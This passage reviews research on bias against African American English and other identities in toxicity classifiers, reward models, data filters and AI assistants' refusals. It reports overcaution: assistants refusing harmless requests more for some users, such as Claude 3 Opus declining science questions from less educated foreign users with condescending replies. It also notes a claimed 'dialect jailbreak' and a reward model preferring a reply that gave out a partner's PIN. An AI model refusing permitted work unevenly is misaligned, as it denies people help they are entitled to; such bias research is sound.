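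| Who labelled the training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers who collected it | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers in the US | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| The researchers who collected it | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers, almost half in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

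Classifiers gave Black-aligned tweets the negative label significantly more often than white-aligned tweets in nine of the 11 comparisons across the five datasets. One showed no difference, and in the other, for racism, the classifier flagged white-aligned tweets more often. Labels from activists produced about as large a gap as labels from crowdworkers, so hiring annotators who care about discrimination is evidently not enough to close it.

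The way researchers collect tweets could explain part of the pattern. Abuse is rare in a random sample, so they search for words they associate with it. The dataset with the largest gap, which Davidson had helped to build, started from a public dictionary of hate speech terms. Some of those terms are common in AAE and much more common on Twitter than the rest of the dictionary, so the search returned a disproportionate amount of AAE. Much of it contained words that annotators found offensive. As with "gay", most of the classifier's training examples of the dialect were therefore labeled offensive.

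Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously. The classifier trained on that dataset labeled 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets hate speech and another 41.8% offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the white-aligned tweets. It flagged more than 99% of both groups, so the word alone practically decided the outcome. This had a disparate impact because the word was 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets.

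But this one word can't explain most of the gap. The classifier flagged about 22% of all black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. The word appeared in only 2.25% of black-aligned tweets, so other words, or harmless features of the dialect, must account for the rest.

Developers of assistants share data too, so a flaw in one popular set of human preferences could affect the refusals of several models.

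### How much of the gap is real?

These numbers are open to a serious objection because the researchers didn't know who spoke AAE. They relied on the Blodgett model, which looks for words typical of Black neighbourhoods. If those include swear words, a tweet may count as AAE partly because it contains profanity, and a toxicity classifier will then flag it for the same reason. Some of the AAE tweets in the data were also genuinely abusive. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and Sap and colleagues say they assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

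Sap and colleagues also tested their classifiers without the dialect model, using 5.4 million tweets from about 4,100 people who had reported their race in a survey. Tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely as those by white users to get the label "offensive". This gap is smaller than the twofold gap between dialects, as we might expect, since many African Americans don't tweet in AAE or do so only sometimes.

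Using self-reported race doesn't rule out a real difference in abuse, because the 1.5 figure is based on all tweets, not only harmless ones. The false positive rates of 46.3% and 9.0% avoid this problem to the extent that the annotators' labels can be trusted, but they depend on the dialect model. The experiment with extra information compares the same tweets under different conditions, so neither a difference in abuse nor a sample skewed toward profanity could explain its result.

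No single test answers the whole objection, but a critic would need a different reason to dismiss each one. I would treat "twice as likely" as a rough estimate for these datasets, not as the rate at which platforms wrongly removed AAE. A better estimate would need posts from known AAE speakers and a reliable judgment of which posts were harmless, and members of a group don't always agree about that.

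### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

If a classifier treats dialect as a sign of abuse, one possible repair is to stop it from using dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried this with adversarial training. One part of the system turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and a second part uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive. A third part, the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. Training adjusts the first part to make the abuse predictions more accurate and the adversary's predictions less accurate, so the numbers gradually lose clues to dialect that aren't needed to predict abuse.

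The method substantially reduced false positives for AAE with little effect on overall performance, but it did not change the labels. If annotators called a harmless AAE tweet abusive, the system was still trained to label it abusive, only with fewer clues to the dialect. Training the adversary also required estimates of dialect, so the method inherited the weaknesses of the model that supplied them.

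This repair is also in tension with the experiment by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators became less likely to call AAE offensive when they were given more information about dialect. Xia and colleagues instead gave the classifier less of that information. Hiding dialect makes sense when it is irrelevant, as with a greeting or a dropped verb. But it may backfire when a word is friendly in one dialect and hostile in another, because the classifier loses a clue to the word's meaning.

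### A post without its setting

Some posts would be ambiguous even with perfect labels, because the classifiers in these studies were given only the words of a single post, without the author, the audience or the rest of the thread. The annotators who labelled Perspective's training data also judged the text alone.

Davidson and colleagues ask how a platform should treat a white user who directs the n-word with a final "-a" at a Black user, and how the two users' relationship should affect the decision. The version ending in "-er" is usually a racist insult, but a victim may repeat it to report what someone else said. A classifier given only the post can't distinguish these cases.

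The evidence that this missing information matters is mostly indirect. The experiment by Sap and colleagues comes closest to isolating its effect, but it gave participants only a guess about dialect or race and did not show them any conversation.

An assistant usually sees the whole conversation, but it generally can't verify who the user is or who will read the result.

### One threshold for everyone

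A skewed score causes harm only when someone acts on it. Suppose a classifier is trained on 200 harmless greetings, 100 in AAE and 100 in mainstream English, and can't distinguish between greetings in the same dialect. Annotators wrongly label 60 of the AAE greetings and 10 of the mainstream English ones as offensive. The classifier learns these proportions, so it gives new AAE greetings a score of 0.6 and new mainstream English greetings a score of 0.1.

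If the platform removes everything that scores above 0.5, it will wrongly remove every new AAE greeting and none of the others, even though the annotators mislabeled only 60% of the AAE greetings they labeled. If the platform raises the threshold to 0.7, all the greetings will stay up, but the scores will be as biased as before.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a threshold can exaggerate or conceal a bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed measures that compare the whole range of scores for each group and don't depend on the threshold a platform chooses.

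A classifier can also rank comments well within every group and still fail when one threshold covers them all. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short". It ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 93% of the time among comments containing "short", and equally often among those containing "tall". For all the comments together, the figure was only 79%, because harmless comments containing "short" outscored many toxic comments without the word.

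Separate thresholds would solve the problem in the simulation. To set them by dialect, the platform would have to guess how each user speaks, and a troll could imitate AAE to get the more lenient threshold.

The harm also depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site reviews every comment before publication and starts with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. This gives the people who write them a small advantage, though the same bias can silence them on other sites.

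A moderation filter that blocks prompts scoring above a fixed threshold would have the same problem as the platform. A model's own refusals have no visible threshold, but the model still learns in training where to stop helping.

### Reward models and AAE

Many developers train assistants with a reward model, which is a model that scores replies. It learns from raters' choices between pairs of replies, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. If the raters misread AAE, the assistant could learn their mistakes through the reward model.

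*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. The researchers used software to translate the prompts and replies into African American English (AAE). On average, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

The mistakes could make an assistant either too strict or too lax with AAE speakers. When a user asked where to euthanize a sick dog, one model preferred a sympathetic answer if the question was in mainstream English but a flat refusal if it was in AAE. Another model correctly preferred a refusal when someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred a reply that gave a PIN when the request was in AAE.

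All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream text than to its machine translation into AAE. Awkward translations may partly explain this, since AAE speakers had rated the output of one of the two translation programs about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored the AAE higher.

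Newer results are also mixed. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and AAE, each with the same correct answer. Eight showed a significant preference for one dialect, but which one depended on the task. On average, the models favoured mainstream English for algorithm problems and AAE for logic and planning, though the effects were small. The models also scored single words without context, and gave higher scores to words found only in the AAE and other dialect texts than to words found only in the mainstream texts.

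Together, the two studies suggest that reward models are less reliable with AAE, but not that they consistently penalize it. Both tested open models, and neither trained an assistant to see whether its refusals changed. Yang's test problems were reasoning tasks, which assistants seldom have cause to refuse.

### Filters on the training data

A language model first learns from a large collection of web text, which developers filter to remove pages they consider toxic or poorly written. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) looked for African American English (AAE) in 12 such collections and found it in as little as 0.007% of documents.

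One widely used collection, C4, excludes any page that contains a word on a block list. According to Deas and colleagues, the list cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%, but cut the documents classed as AAE from about 447,000 to 281,000, or by 37%. They also tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove text classed as AAE than text classed as mainstream English.

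The objection about inferred dialect is much stronger here. Deas and colleagues used the same Blodgett model to classify web pages, although it was trained on tweets. Three AAE speakers then read about 1,000 of the C4 documents it had identified as AAE. They found features of AAE in 45% of the documents that the model rated 50–60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and names of rappers. A filter that removes such pages may be working properly, so the 13 out of 16 figure is weak evidence of bias against AAE speakers.

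*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports an experiment in which filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognizing it. A model trained on little abuse and little African American English (AAE) might well confuse the two, but it could also miss abuse in AAE or answer whatever it is asked. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused less often when the instructions were in AAE, and more often when the user said he was Black.

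## Do AI assistants refuse some users more than others?

In tests, some AI assistants have refused some users more often than others. The groups refused more often have differed between models, and almost all the evidence comes from invented users. Researchers send an assistant matched prompts, which differ only in the feature under test, such as the user's stated race. If the assistant answers a question from a user who says he is white but refuses the same question from one who says he is Black, the question's content can't be the reason. The next section covers refusals that depend on the group a request is about, regardless of who sends it.

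### Guessing a user's politics

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Each conversation began with a short biography of the user, then a sensitive request. ChatGPT wrote five biographies for each group. The groups included liberals and conservatives, men and women, four ethnic groups, three age groups and the fans of every team in the National Football League (NFL). GPT-4o classified the replies to more than 225,000 requests and counted a change of subject as a refusal.

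The clearest differences concerned politics:

| Request | Refused when the user was conservative | Refused when the user was liberal |
|---|---|---|
| For a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| For a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

In a study by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 usually refused people who asked it to argue against their own side. A liberal student defending the abolition of public healthcare in a debate would have had more trouble than a conservative classmate with the same task. The refusal rates are high because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some, but not all, of 22 trial users, so only the gaps between users are informative.

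GPT-3.5 also behaved as if it had inferred the politics of users who never mentioned them. Li and colleagues measured how closely each user's pattern of refusals across all the requests correlated with the average pattern for declared conservatives, then subtracted its correlation with the pattern for declared liberals. A higher score means the model treated the user more like a conservative. White, male and older users scored higher than Black, female and younger ones, in line with how these groups tend to vote. Among the five Hispanic users, a Cuban American scored −0.05 and the others between −0.21 and −0.28. Cuban Americans lean more Republican than other Hispanic Americans, but one biography is weak evidence. NFL fans' scores also rose with the share of Republicans among their team's real fans (correlation 0.42).

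When users asked for dangerous or illegal information, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. This evidence is weaker because two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, written from the same instructions, also got significantly different refusal rates on these requests. The gender gap, based on five invented women and five invented men, could therefore come from other details in their biographies. It's also unclear whom the model treated worse, because Li and colleagues based these requests on uses that OpenAI's terms prohibited. GPT-3.5's lower refusal rate for men may mean that it wrongly helped them more often.

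### A villager takes a science test

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, avoided that ambiguity by asking mostly harmless questions. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions, and put a short biography of the user before each one. They recorded a refusal whenever the model chose none of the answers.

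| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude 3 Opus refused less educated foreign users three times as often as users who were given no biography. Neither trait had much effect without the other, so a test that varied only education or only nationality could have missed the increase. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

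One invented user, Alexei, came from a small Russian village and liked fishing and old cars. When a less educated Russian user asked which bombs release much of their energy as heat, Claude said it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. When the same question came without a biography, Claude correctly answered nuclear bombs. It also declined to tell a less educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle.

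Some of these failures may have been misunderstandings. Claude began one reply to a question about investing with a stage direction about speaking in broken English, then described life "in my village". The prompt was just a biography followed by a question, so Claude may have taken the biography for a character it was supposed to play. But in another reply it called a technical question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", which is a judgment about the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users.

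The biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and Alexei's was in broken English, so his grammar could have mattered as much as his schooling. A further experiment changed the education level while keeping the wording and hobbies nearly the same. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian but only 69.3% for a less educated one. For Americans, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. These results do not separate refusals from wrong answers, but they make it unlikely that grammar explains the whole effect.

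### Stating an identity and sounding like it

People seldom begin a conversation by describing themselves, but they do write in their own dialect. Haq and Saldías compared these two signals of a user's identity. They asked two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B, for a one-sentence response to each of 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics.

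They sent each opening in six versions, which produced 26,628 responses. In three versions the user introduced himself, in standard English, as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three had no biography and gave the instruction in plain English, AAE or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The AAE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

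Qwen never refused, so all the results on refusals come from Gemma. The table shows its refusals for about 2,200 prompts in each version.

| What the prompt contained | Refused | Number of open refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Biography: Black | 28.9% | 7 |
| Biography: white | 20.7% | 15 |
| Biography: Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 |
| No biography, AAE | 5.4% | 3 |
| No biography, plain English | 4.5% | 5 |
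| No biography, Singlish | 0.8% | 2 |

After adjusting for differences between prompts, Haq and Saldías estimated that Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. They also describe this as a 400% increase in the odds of refusal, based on a statistical model of the odds for a given prompt. But Gemma treated about two thirds of the prompts the same way in all six versions, and in the raw counts the odds were about 56% higher.

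Haq and Saldías call the low rates for AAE and Singlish a "dialect jailbreak", a jailbreak being a way around a model's safeguards. They think safety training reacts to explicit identity words and overlooks dialect. The table doesn't support this for AAE. The rate fell from 28.9% to 5.4% when the user both switched to AAE and dropped the biography. It was slightly lower, at 4.5%, for plain English without a biography, so removing the biography accounts for practically all of the drop.

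Singlish got fewer refusals than plain English. But the study used only one sentence for each dialect, so any peculiarity of that sentence could have affected the result. The Singlish one asked the model to "write one short sentence answer", which may have been clearer. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from language models and checked them against linguistic guides, but they did not recruit native speakers. The published AAE prompt contains a garbled phrase, "hit with a me", and is at best a rough guide to how Gemma would treat an actual AAE speaker.

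### Safety or confusion?

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were open, and the white user got more of those than the Black user. The other 97.8% were soft refusals, many of which included a request for "the full prompt" or more context.

The prompts were incomplete. If a sales executive asks for help and sends only "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as", it's reasonable to ask him for the rest.

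Haq and Saldías reply that every version used the same fragments, so confusion should have affected all of them equally. Their reply assumes that the biography doesn't change how confusing a fragment is. An encyclopedia fragment may look like a pasting error when it follows a salesman's request for help, but like a sentence to complete when there is no biography. This would explain why all three biographies, including the one of a white person, raised the refusal rate from under 5% to between 19% and 29%.

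Another possibility is that any mention of race makes some models more cautious. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested prompts containing demographic personas and found high refusal rates in several Llama models and Gemma 2 for both Black and white personas. These results are only loosely comparable, since a persona can be a role for the model to play rather than a description of the user. Gemma 3 was also more likely to refuse on politics and religion than on gender, which is consistent with a safety response. Confusion could also explain this difference if fragments about political theory are harder to complete.

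Neither explanation easily accounts for the study's firmest result, a gap of about eight points between the Black and white users, whose introductions differed by one word. But a safety rule may not be the cause. One Gemma reply to the Black user, about anarchism in Algeria, ended by wishing him luck with his sales work. If the word "Black" makes the model's replies chattier, they may also include more questions, even when the model hasn't classed the request as unacceptable.

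The researchers checked 504 replies by hand to see whether the model had completed the task, but they didn't check the reasons for its failures. Many of the 1,705 soft refusals probably aren't refusals in the sense used here. They still meant that the Black user had to send an extra message more often than the white user did. Repeating the test with complete questions would show how much of the gap comes from the incomplete ones.

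If the gap is real, it differs from the dialect problem in moderation. Classifiers that researchers trained on tweets penalized AAE even when nobody mentioned race. With Gemma, the higher refusal rate came from the stated identity, and AAE made little difference. This is closer to what happened with the early toxicity classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high score. A company that tested Gemma only with AAE prompts would have missed most of the gap.

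Haq and Saldías also found that both models gave dialect users less sanitized answers. They scored each answer with a classifier that rates, from 0 to 1, how negatively a text portrays people, then subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. The average difference was 0.016 higher for Singlish than for plain English, and 0.006 higher for AAE.

These differences are tiny, and it's debatable whether they harm anyone. A blunter answer may also be more informative. Gemma mentioned a former congressman's prison term when the instruction was in AAE, but only his "legal troubles" and an investigation to a user who said he was Black. Yet it also mentioned prison to a user who said he was white, and it left out the congressman's legal problems entirely when the instruction was in Singlish.

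### When the dialect is in the material

A second 2026 study, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues), mainly examines stereotypes but also reports refusals for AAE. It gave three models 2,019 AAE tweets and a mainstream English version of each, and asked them to rate every tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

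Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts containing a tweet in African American English and 39% of those containing the mainstream English version. When a prompt contained both versions, the model refused 11% of the time. Refusing such a prompt means refusing both tweets, so this rate is necessarily the same for both dialects. DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model refused almost nothing.

Here too, AAE made only a small difference, and only in one model. But the AAE was in the tweets and the instructions were always in standard English, so the result is weak evidence about how models treat users who write in AAE themselves. Llama usually objected to profiling or judging people, which is a good reason to refuse to rate a stranger's stupidity from a tweet. The models that complied often produced the stereotypes. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions of the tweets side by side, it rated the mainstream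 versions 2.9 for intelligence on average and the AAE versions 2.3.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. Its refusal rate fell sharply, to 5.46% for prompts with AAE and 2.85% for those with mainstream English. But the AAE rate, which had been 1.1 times the mainstream rate, was now 1.9 times as high.

### Zulu, German and a Russian connection

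An assistant can also treat people differently because of their language or location. In a February 2026 conference paper, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements and questions, which they translated into 13 languages. For the eight models available online, they used virtual private networks to connect from 12 countries.

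"Hard moderation" meant a complete refusal. "Soft moderation" covered evasions, partial answers, heavy disclaimers and false information, but also some replies that most people would consider good. For example, a reply counted as soft moderation when the model disagreed with a claim that gay people burden society and explained why. These moderation rates therefore don't measure over-refusal, though comparing them between languages is still informative.

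Zulu had the highest combined rate of complete refusals and soft moderation, 33.8%, and Portuguese the lowest, 22.4%. German's combined rate was 27.6%, but it had the most complete refusals of any language, 13.3%, about twice the rate for English. Zulu stood out for soft moderation, at 24.9% compared with 14.3% for German. A study that counted only complete refusals would have ranked German speakers as the worst off and missed the soft moderation that made up most of Zulu's combined rate.

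Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models respond more cautiously in Zulu because they have seen little of it in training. The models may also have failed to understand some prompts, since the study's categories of soft moderation include irrelevant answers and requests for clarification. Bad translation probably isn't the main cause. The Zulu prompts came from Google Translate and the German ones from DeepL, which the researchers considered more accurate, but native speakers reviewed the translations and made only minor edits.

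The results for location are harder to trust because the available models varied by location. Connections from Russia had the highest overall rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but only three of the eight online models worked there. These included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest combined rate of any model, but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest. Russia's rate could therefore be high even if every model treated users there like everyone else. It also didn't differ significantly from the rates for Cuba and Iran, where only DeepSeek was available.

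Comparing one model with itself avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time for connections from India, about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil. However, the researchers singled out this case because it varied so much, and they asked each question only once. They also drew up to half of the statements in each set at random, so the statements may have differed between the three countries. When they instead told another model, Qwen 2.5, where the user was, its moderation rate didn't change significantly.

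The largest difference by location was in access. Seven of the eight online models were unavailable in Iran and Cuba because their providers blocked both countries, so users there couldn't use them even for harmless questions.

### Newer models and stored memory

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. A search turned up no published test of whether the leading companies' current assistants refuse some users more than others. The older results are a poor guide to what such a test would find, because Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 behaved so differently on the same questions, as did Gemma and Qwen.

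Many assistants now save facts about a user and reuse them in later conversations, which makes the question more pressing. Li and colleagues and Poole-Dayan and colleagues both warned in 2024 that this could turn an artificial test into an everyday situation. Haq and Saldías put user biographies in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. They argue that if an assistant stores a user's race there, that person could face extra refusals in every conversation after mentioning it once. The user would have little chance of noticing, because they wouldn't see the answers other people get.

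No test of this turned up either. The closest study was *The Personalization Trap* (2025), which gave 15 models questions about emotions with and without a stored profile of the user and counted how many answers changed. The same comparison would work for requests that an assistant might refuse.

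## Do AI assistants refuse requests about some groups or countries more than others?

In tests, many assistants have refused requests about some groups or countries more often than similar requests about others. The user's identity plays no part in these results. One small model refused 16% of harmless statements about Jews, almost twice its rate for harmless statements in general. In March 2026, several well-known models often refused to write protest flyers against China's president but always wrote them against the US president.

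A refusal can help or hurt the people a request is about. Refusing to write a story that ridicules transgender women protects them. If a model refuses such requests less often when the target is another group, that group gets less protection. But if a transgender woman asks for help with a speech about being transgender, a refusal makes it harder for her to speak about her own experience. A high refusal rate could therefore mean that a group is better protected or that its members get less help, depending on which requests the researchers tested.

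### Requests to demean a group

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, used only malicious requests. They turned 800 requests from an existing safety dataset into templates, such as a request for a blog post suggesting that a given group is unworthy of good healthcare. They wrote one version of each template for each of 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

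A model should refuse all of these requests, and the three models usually did. In a hand-checked sample of 500 replies, about 86% were refusals. But the models failed to refuse more often for some groups than for others. Among the ten religions, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Among the 21 nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three for refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were near the bottom. Every model complied most often with requests to demean heterosexuals. Gemini and Llama complied least often when the target was transgender people and most often when it was men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

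In one case, a model declined to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. In another, a user asked for an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs in technology. The model said it didn't intend to perpetuate stereotypes, then argued that Canadians may struggle to assert themselves. Khorramrouz and Levy call this a "partial refusal", although the user got the essay. Their automated sorting recognized full refusals very reliably but often confused partial refusals with compliance, so the rates of full refusal are more trustworthy than the rates of partial refusal.

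This is roughly the opposite of the bias in Facebook's software, which was strictest about insults to white people. Someone who thinks the rules should consider who holds power may accept a model that protects men less than transgender women, but that reasoning doesn't justify protecting Taoists less, since they are a small minority in most countries. The developers' safety training may have included many examples of abuse against Jews and Muslims and few against Taoists, but Khorramrouz and Levy had no access to the training data and did not test this.

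### Harmless statements about a group

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmless text as well as hateful text. Most of the models were small, and all were fairly old by 2026. The largest of the four prompt collections, ToxiGen, has about 251,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups, half hateful and half harmless.

Llama 3.1 8B refused to engage with 8.6% of the harmless statements. The rate was 11.5% for statements about Latinos and 16.3% for statements about Jews, which gives suppression ratios of about 1.3 and 1.9. When given a statement from someone who loved their people and was "proud to be Jewish", an older model, Llama 3 8B, answered that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Jigsaw's early toxicity classifier made much the same mistake with "I am a gay man".

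These rates probably overstate how often users are refused. A ToxiGen prompt is a statement with no task attached, and a model may interpret it as a request to endorse or continue the statement. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 0.5% of 7,201 harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

Refusal rates varied more between models than between groups. On the harmless ToxiGen statements, they ranged from 0.6% for a DeepSeek model to 50% for Airavata, a small Indian model. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behaviour is fairly stable within a family of models. But refusal rates can fall considerably within a family. Llama 3 8B refused 17.1% of these statements, while the later, much larger Llama 3.3 70B refused 2.0%.

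Models that refused more harmless requests were no better at preventing abuse. On a collection of borderline requests, the correlation between a model's rate of wrongful refusals and its rate of harmful replies was practically zero (−0.03). Qwen 2.5 7B wrongly refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave harmful replies to 0.2% of the harmful ones, while Airavata wrongly refused 41% and gave harmful replies to 12%. A better model can therefore make fewer errors of both kinds.

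For Llama 3.1 8B, the group with the most wrongful refusals did not have the lowest rate of harmful replies. The model gave harmful replies to 0.19% of the hateful statements about Jews and 0.04% of those about Muslims. This is weak evidence, since the percentages represent roughly 19 and four replies. Al Hasan and Biswas also used two AI judges, which agreed closely about refusals, but the overall rate of harmful replies for this model was ten times as high under the second judge as under the first.

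Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. Their figures support this for Airavata, which gave harmful replies to 9.0% of hateful statements about people with mental disabilities, compared with 4.2% for all groups. None of the other models clearly did worst on disability. DeepSeek-R1 7B, for example, had its lowest rate of harmful replies for mental disability and its highest for Jews.

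### What the filters flag

Even when a model answers a request, a moderation filter may block the reply. Proebsting and colleagues tested five filtering services: OpenAI's, Google's, Jigsaw's Perspective, Llama Guard (a filter built on Meta's Llama) and Anthropic's Claude, using a moderation prompt published by Anthropic. The Claude results show how it judges text when used as a filter, which may differ from how it handles a user's request.

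The researchers assembled seven datasets. Four held about 544,000 short texts, mostly comments and tweets. The other three held about 24,000 texts closer to what people ask an AI to write, including plots of films and television episodes. The researchers used existing labels to decide which short texts were harmless, and counted a plot as acceptable if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for teenagers.

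The nine identity groups were men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT and disabled people. The table gives the group with the highest suppression ratio for each service.

| Service | Comments and tweets | Plots and other longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
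| Google | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

The last two services return scores, so their ratios compare a group's median score with the overall median and don't show how many texts a site would block. Perspective came closest to equal treatment, which suggests that its makers' work on this problem since they noticed the "gay man" error has helped.

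Men and white people top several of the lists, so the errors don't fall only on marginalized groups. Text about non-Christian religions was the only category that every service treated more harshly after the researchers adjusted for the other identities, text length and dataset type.

OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged only about 3% of the longer texts, so its ratio of 5.05 for men implies a rate of about 15% for those about men. Claude had a lower ratio but a higher base rate of 8%. It wrongly flagged about 25% of the texts about men.

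Violence in the plots may explain much of this. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged longer texts for each service, and violence was the most common theme for four of the five services. If films about men contain more shootings, a filter that responds only to violence will flag them more often. Flagging a shooting may also be correct under the company's own policy, even if the film is suitable for a 13-year-old. In that case, the block isn't an over-refusal in the sense used here.

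The filters made mistakes that follow familiar stereotypes. They disproportionately flagged text about disability as self-harm, text about gay or straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful.

Google's figures are harder to interpret because its service also scores neutral topics, such as "Health" and "Religion & Belief". A story set in a mosque should score high for religion, so part of Google's 3.58 may be accurate labelling. A high topic score does harm only if an operator blocks that topic.

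Proebsting and colleagues also looked at artificial sentences, which Dixon and colleagues had built by swapping identity words into fixed phrases, to separate the effect of identity words from the effect of plots. OpenAI had trained its filter on similar sentences. The filter's ratio was zero for six of the nine groups and 0.1 for non-Christians, but 3.6 for LGBT people and 1.8 for straight people. The training evidently worked for most identities but not for sexual orientation.

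Political text was another common casualty. Of 50 short texts that OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged, 42 mentioned politics.

### Protest flyers and limericks

The largest difference by country comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and made one of the models, but the Board reports that Meta had no role in the research.

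The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government as a whole. It wrote seven prompts about each target and sent every prompt five times. Excluding technical failures, it collected 13,524 responses.

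Two of the seven prompts were requests for critical material. One mentioned a protest in the country and was for a flyer critiquing the target, and the other was for a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests for restrictive countries and 14% for the freer ones. Evasions, including limericks that contained no criticism, counted as refusals.

The other five prompts showed no significant gap in refusals. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the government, and the models refused 41% of the time for both sets of countries. The other two asked for a justification of violence or a violent limerick, and the models refused more than 90% of the time for both sets. The main result therefore rests on at most 4,000 of the 13,524 responses.

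The average also hides large differences between models. The table shows eight of the ten, with about 200 requests behind each percentage.

| Model | Refused, freer countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
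| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was cautious no matter whom a request was about, while two models refused no requests. Models from the same company can differ as much as models from rival companies, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did.

The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, after adjusting for differences between models, countries and targets. The size of this overall gap is uncertain because the estimate is based on only ten countries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.

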